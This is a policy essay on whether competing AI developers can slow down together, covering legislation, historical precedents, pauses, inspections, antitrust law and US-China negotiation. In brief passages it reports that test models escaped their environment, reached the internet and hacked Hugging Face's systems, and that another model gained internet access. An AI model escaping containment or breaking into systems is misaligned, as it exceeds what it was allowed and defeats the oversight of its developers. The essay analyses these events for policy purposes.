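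Senator Mark Kelly's bill would tax AI use, AI companies' "excess profits" and digital advertising (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'*, 2026). It would also raise unemployment benefits to at least 75 percent of wages for 26 weeks. Only the tax on AI use would directly change what a firm gains by automating another job. The higher benefits would make a layoff less harmful. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax that large AI companies would pay in shares, giving the government half of each company and the public a dividend. This resembles what Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend for an economy where AI does nearly everything, although a government with half the votes could also influence the companies directly. Neither bill had a co-sponsor in September.

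Senator Ron Wyden proposed two bills in October. One would tax data centres and exclude them from certain tax breaks (Bramwell, 2026, *Sen. Ron Wyden Pushes Bills to Tax Data Centers, Aid Displaced Workers*). That would make AI more expensive for both helpful and harmful uses. The other would extend unemployment benefits to 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' Senate leader, supports the second bill.

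New York may start collecting information needed to design a better tax. In June 2026 its legislature passed a bill requiring employers to report each year how AI affects their hiring, layoffs, working hours and tasks. According to the National Law Review, the requirement would be the first of its kind in the country if the governor signed the bill. The reports can't show where dismissed workers used to spend their wages, but they could show whether AI mostly leads firms to dismiss workers or to stop hiring. If firms have mostly stopped hiring, a tax on layoffs would miss most of the jobs lost.

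## Can rival AI developers slow down together?

If AI were going to replace human workers on much the same schedule whatever anyone did, developers would gain nothing by agreeing to slow down. The founders of Mechanize, an American start-up that builds simulated workplaces where AI systems practise office jobs, come close to this view. In *The Future of AI Is Already Written* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil argue that people discover technologies more than they choose them. They say that once the necessary parts exist, somebody puts them together, and often several people do at about the same time. For example, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876.

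Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue that competition pushes developers toward full automation. An employer will pay more for AI that does a whole job than for AI that helps someone do it, so developers who build only the second kind lose customers. Similarly, a country that refuses full automation falls behind one that accepts it. On their view, a developer can decide only whether to build the technology or leave it to someone else. They also expect full automation to make people far richer, so they aren't looking for a way to stop the race.

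The history of simultaneous invention is good evidence that few inventions depend on one person, but much weaker evidence about how long an invention can be delayed. Nobody tried to hold back the telephone, so we can't tell from Bell and Gray whether a determined government could have delayed it by fifteen years. A delay can be worthwhile even if the technology eventually arrives, because it gives workers more time to retrain and developers more time to make AI safe.

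Believing that the race is inevitable can also help make it inevitable. In the earlier example of developers A and B, a 12 percent chance that B would hold back was enough to make A hold back too. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes "a collective fatalism in the industry", the assumption that somebody will eventually invent whatever can be invented.

### When does rivalry decide?

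The political scientist Allan Dafoe gave a more careful account in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Societies choose technologies for many reasons, including religion, habit and politics. But a society whose choices leave it poor or badly armed may lose a war to its neighbours or feel forced to copy them. Over centuries, technology can therefore seem to have dictated history, even though people were free to choose at every step. How free they really are depends on how intense the rivalry is and how much the technology helps them compete.

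Japan's rulers, for example, kept most foreigners out and let gunmaking stagnate for more than two centuries after the early 1600s. This did them little harm because they had no wars to fight. Then American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army and navy.

On this account AI is a hard case, because the rivalry is intense and the technology helps with almost everything. But AI companies in the same country, unlike rival countries such as the United States and China, compete under a government that can change the rules for all of them at once. Parliament could have done this for the Staffordshire potters who asked for a law against their own use of child labour.

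### Cloned sheep and secret anthrax

People have held back some technologies that would have given somebody an advantage. Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, and Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys by the same method. Nobody is known to have cloned a person, even though the United Nations has adopted only a non-binding declaration against it and the United States has no federal law forbidding it.

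Human cloning, however, offers little quick reward. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 embryos, and a human clone would take about twenty years to grow up. No company has lost customers to a competitor that cloned people, and no general worries about falling behind in cloning. AI, by contrast, can pay for itself within months. Cloning is therefore evidence that shared disapproval can stop a technology when its rewards are small and slow.

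Biological weapons are a better test, because the United States and the Soviet Union were armed and afraid of each other. Richard Nixon gave up America's programme in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing or stockpiling such weapons but included no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and went on to build the largest germ weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people.

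The restraint failed on one side, as AI developers fear theirs would. Yet the United States did not restart its own programme, and it doesn't seem to have lost much. Biological weapons act slowly, are hard to aim and can infect the attacker's own people, and America already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Biological weapons also had no private customers. A country that gave up advanced AI would have no obvious substitute for it, and would have to take a useful product away from the public. The two cases show that people can restrain a useful technology, but not that they can restrain one as useful as AI.

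### What AI developers asked for

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two models it was testing had escaped from their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The following week, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It opened with 1,134 signatures (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and soon had 1,171. The signatories included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

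They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting the pace of the whole industry, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

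The statement is some of the best evidence on whether the people racing to develop AI endorse the race, because it concerns limits that would bind every company. But the signatories volunteered, so they don't represent all their colleagues, and they asked only to have the option of slowing down. Signing also requires very little. Even a developer that fully intended to race would have a reason to sign, because it would still want its rivals to hold back.

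John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed for a more modest reason, to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Common knowledge means everyone knows something and knows that the others know it. This can help if the race is a coordination game, but it wouldn't be enough in a prisoner's dilemma.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Meta declined to comment, ABC11 reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that companies first let outside evaluators work inside them, that developers in democratic countries then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments finally seek agreement with authoritarian states. Sam Altman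 of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported the plan within days.

Three years earlier, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, had asked for a six-month pause. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little then, because the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers couldn't have studied how to prevent either. Today's models can misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the danger. This answers a common objection to slowing down, that nobody would know what to do with the time.

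### Zuckerberg's case against coordination

Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown a few days after Amodei's essay. He wrote that developers already have a strong reason to make AI agents behave, because people won't want agents that don't do what they ask. He added that developers face "significant liability" for harm, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Meta had delayed its own agent, Muse, for several months to make it safer, without asking anyone else to do the same. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, similarly thinks companies should pause if they find their products unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can".

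This is a good argument about faults that customers can see. Someone whose shopping agent keeps buying the wrong things will switch to another. But the models that hacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so no customer had a chance to reject them. And liability works only if the company survives the harm and can afford to pay for it.

Zuckerberg's example counts against the claim that no company can slow down alone. A delay of several months is longer than any pause OpenAI or Anthropic announced in 2026. But Meta delayed only the release of one product and could continue its research in the meantime.

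### Pauses of a few weeks

OpenAI paused parts of its work more than once in 2026. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, August 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

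The first and last of these pauses followed failures to contain OpenAI's models. A company in that position has reasons to stop that have nothing to do with its rivals, such as lawsuits and alarmed staff. The pauses show that a leading developer can stop for a week or two without dropping out of the race. They are weaker evidence that it would stop because of a danger it shares with everyone else.

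Anthropic's delay is more interesting because no incident prompted it. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to keep thieves from copying its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

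*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports a much smaller effect. In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. At that rate, Anthropic would have to delay pretraining by about two weeks to postpone those capabilities by one day. The main reason is probably that staff can keep running smaller experiments during the delay and finding better methods to use when pretraining starts in January.

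Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because six weeks without a new model might cost Anthropic sales while hardly affecting when AI becomes dangerous. But the smaller the real delay, the less Anthropic gave up in the race, and the less we can infer about whether a developer would accept a serious loss for safety.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland expects this to cause a longer delay than postponing a training run, because the wait applies again to every new model and keeps researchers from using their best AI. If Anthropic continued the practice as AI took over more of the research, the full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of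 60 to 90 days, which Amodei suggests the law should require, would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians from a forecasting model with very wide ranges.

Investors could have made a slowdown harder. Martin notes that AI shares fell in the week after Amodei's September essay, and that companies preparing to sell shares have a strong reason not to slow down. But *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November, the largest such sale on record. The buyers knew that Anthropic's chief executive wanted a slowdown. They may have thought that it would cost them little, or that it would never happen.

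### Who gains from a slower race?

If everyone slows down together, whoever is ahead stays ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company is currently winning. He objects to letting the industry police itself. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, makes the harsher charge that mandatory testing and limits on open-source models would shut out smaller companies that can't afford to comply.

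The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists a related complaint about the July statement, that AI companies were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma can want a rule for everyone and still refuse to stop first, so the request isn't necessarily hypocritical.

The suspicion has a precedent, though. Blackburn mill owners agreed to shorten hours, and the agreement helped the wealthier firms expand. Amodei replied to critics in August that people outside Silicon Valley tend to see regulation as a limit on corporate power, and that a lot depends on the regulation's content. According to Fortune (2026), he also said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies down.

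We can check the rules without guessing at anyone's motives. Suppose a mandatory test costs $20 million per model. A company that spends $10 billion a year on its models would hardly notice, but one that spends $100 million would use a fifth of its annual budget on each test. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier has nearly the opposite effect. It doesn't delay a company well behind the frontier, and it gives the leader's rivals time to catch up. Amodei's proposals include measures of both kinds, so exempting small developers from the expensive ones would answer much of the criticism, though not Karpf's question about who should be in charge.

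### What would the limit measure?

An agreement to slow down has to set limits on each side that an outsider can check. Developers have at least three such limits to choose from.

One option is a threshold for what a model can do. Amodei wants the government to block models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Such a threshold targets the danger directly, but the parties have to agree on how dangerous a model is and how safe it must be. Lifland expects disputes over this to be unavoidable because no one can measure the risks well today.

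The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity more easily than they can judge a model's goals. But a company also needs chips to serve its customers, so inspectors would have to know what each chip was being used for. Better methods would also let researchers achieve more with the same number of chips, so the cap would have to fall over time to have the same effect.

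The third candidate, a waiting period, is the simplest to describe, but it is hard to decide what counts as a new model. If the wait applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", as Amodei proposes, a company could avoid it by making a series of small improvements that each fall just short of that threshold. Lifland's estimates are based on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every incremental improvement.

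AI developers who agree to limit some activities will probably compete harder in those the agreement leaves out. In 1922 the naval powers agreed to limit their battleships, and then began competing to build cruisers, which they had limited in size but not in number. If AI developers capped only the size of training runs, they would presumably put more effort into everything that happens after training.

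### Letting inspectors in

Each developer also needs to know whether the others are keeping the agreement. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly the same access as employees, who can check a company's practices and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks similarly. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September and has begun working with them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia endorsed outside evaluators in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump presented on September 29.

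This is progress, but it is voluntary. A company that invites evaluators in can also ask them to leave, perhaps when it has something to hide. Anthropic's evaluators also can't tell Anthropic what OpenAI is doing unless OpenAI gives its own evaluators the same access and lets them share what they find. Amodei therefore wants the law to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company.

AI might be easier to monitor than germ weapons were. The Soviet Union could hide anthrax production inside ordinary-looking laboratories, whereas training a frontier model takes huge data centres that use as much electricity as a city. But inspectors at a data centre would still have to work out whether it was training a new model or running an existing one for customers. They could also miss a few people developing a better training method with a modest number of chips.

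AI Futures Project argues that the US government could require American companies to slow down today with almost no further preparation. The July statement says that the world lacks the tools, but it is about an international effort, so the two disagree less than it seems. A government can send officials into companies on its own territory but needs permission to send them abroad.

### Promises with conditions

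A developer that slows down first risks being the only one to do so. A conditional promise can remove that risk because it takes effect only when enough others have made the same promise. In the example with A and B, A expected −150 if it held back while B built. A can promise to hold back only if B promises too without risking that outcome, as long as B can't secretly break its word.

Anthropic has come close to such a promise. In June 2026 it said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same in a way it could verify. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that this is unusual for a company that leads its market. But Anthropic stopped short of a commitment, and it noted that a credible pause would have to specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides. OpenAI has promised less. It told CNN that it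 agreed with potentially pacing AI and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

The parties would also have to decide how many of them must sign before the agreement takes effect. If everyone must, Zuckerberg can block it by keeping Meta out, but if it starts without Meta, Meta gains ground while the others wait. Countries faced the same problem when they agreed to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The treaty took effect only once at least 11 countries with two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals had ratified it, and its members then restricted trade in them with countries that stayed out. Agreement was also easier because chemical companies could develop substitutes. A similar deal on AI could start once companies with most of the world's AI chips had signed, and members could refuse to sell chips to the rest. Nobody has drafted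 such a deal that governments are ready to sign.

### Would a pause be legal?

Felstead argues that a court could find a joint AI pause illegal under American antitrust law, because it is an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. The law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict what they supply, whatever their reasons. For example, all the bakers in a town could go to prison for agreeing to bake less bread, which would raise its price.

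The legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. A company that pauses on its own makes no agreement, so it faces little risk. A formal contract between companies to pause together carries the most. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed something in between, in which each developer signs a contract with a common auditor. If one company's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that company pauses, and the others pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the problem. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still restrict what another can sell.

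Written commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating make a pause trustworthy, but they also make it easier to challenge in court because they help to prove that competitors made an agreement.

The companies could argue that safety justified slowing down together. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding because, it said, cheap engineering endangers the public. Judges might be more sympathetic to the AI companies, because an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought anything from them. But a company that lost could owe three times the damage it caused, and state prosecutors could sue even if the federal government had promised not to. Felstead thinks this prospect alone is enough to deter companies.

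The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on agreements between competitors, and several commenters have asked them to protect cooperation on safety. New guidance would help, but a law would help more, because companies that stop work when the law requires it aren't conspiring. Felstead warns against a general exemption, which companies could use to shield ordinary price-fixing.

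### Making it expensive to cheat

Penalties matter most when developers would race even if they trusted each other, as A and B would at a 15 percent chance of disaster. At that risk, A does better by building than by holding back, by 30 if B holds back and by 32.5 if B builds. A fine of 33 would remove the temptation in both cases. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the fine would have to be 66.

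Fines would have to be enormous to deter a company like OpenAI. At the end of September it was reportedly seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and a $1 billion fine is less than a tenth of a percent of that. Blocking the model is a stronger penalty because it takes away what the company stood to gain. Amodei wants the government to be able to block both the release of a dangerous model and its use inside the company. Without the power to block internal use, a company could keep an illegal model to itself and use it to build the next one.

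The White House accord has no comparable sanction. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as a deliberately light one-page document that leaves the companies to police themselves. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. Amodei signed it and called it "a start".

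### How far can America slow down alone?

American developers can't slow down indefinitely if Chinese developers don't. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If Chinese developers kept their present pace, American developers would use up that lead by stopping completely for 6 to 12 months, or by working at half speed for twice as long. Amodei wants an extra year or two to work on alignment, so by his own figures a purely American slowdown probably wouldn't provide enough time.

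The lead could last longer than this suggests. Chinese developers learn from American models, so they might progress more slowly if those models improved more slowly. Amodei also wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China, which could widen the gap. But chip restrictions may make China less willing to sign an agreement.

Lifland thinks that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, so he considers an agreement with China practically essential. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, American developers would resume and go as slowly as they could without losing. The AI Futures Project's full plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as "both infeasible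 and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not be the first to build such AI and the benefits are so large. Most of this disagreement depends on how long the safety work will take, which nobody knows.

There are few arrangements so far that would help rival AI developers slow down together. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either side builds. Neither government has agreed to let the other inspect its data centres.

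### A ban in Congress and a reluctant president

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). It has not become law. By November, Casar was prioritizing a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.

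A law like this would require every American developer to stop, so none would have to trust the others, and complying wouldn't breach antitrust law. It would also give the government penalties to enforce. But it would make measurement harder, because a court would have to decide which traits make a system a precursor of superintelligence. The narrower ban would also be hard to define. Amodei points out that developers have used AI for years for mundane parts of their research, such as writing code that filters data, so lawmakers would have to distinguish this from an AI designing its own successor. Neither ban would bind developers in China.

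Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which makes new AI legislation more likely. It would still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto. Trump's statements about AI have been inconsistent. On September 14 he called the fear that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, September 2026). In early November he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026).

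If his remark about guardrails reflects his real position, he shares the companies' worry that America would slow down and China wouldn't. An agreement that also bound China would address that worry, but only the president can negotiate one.
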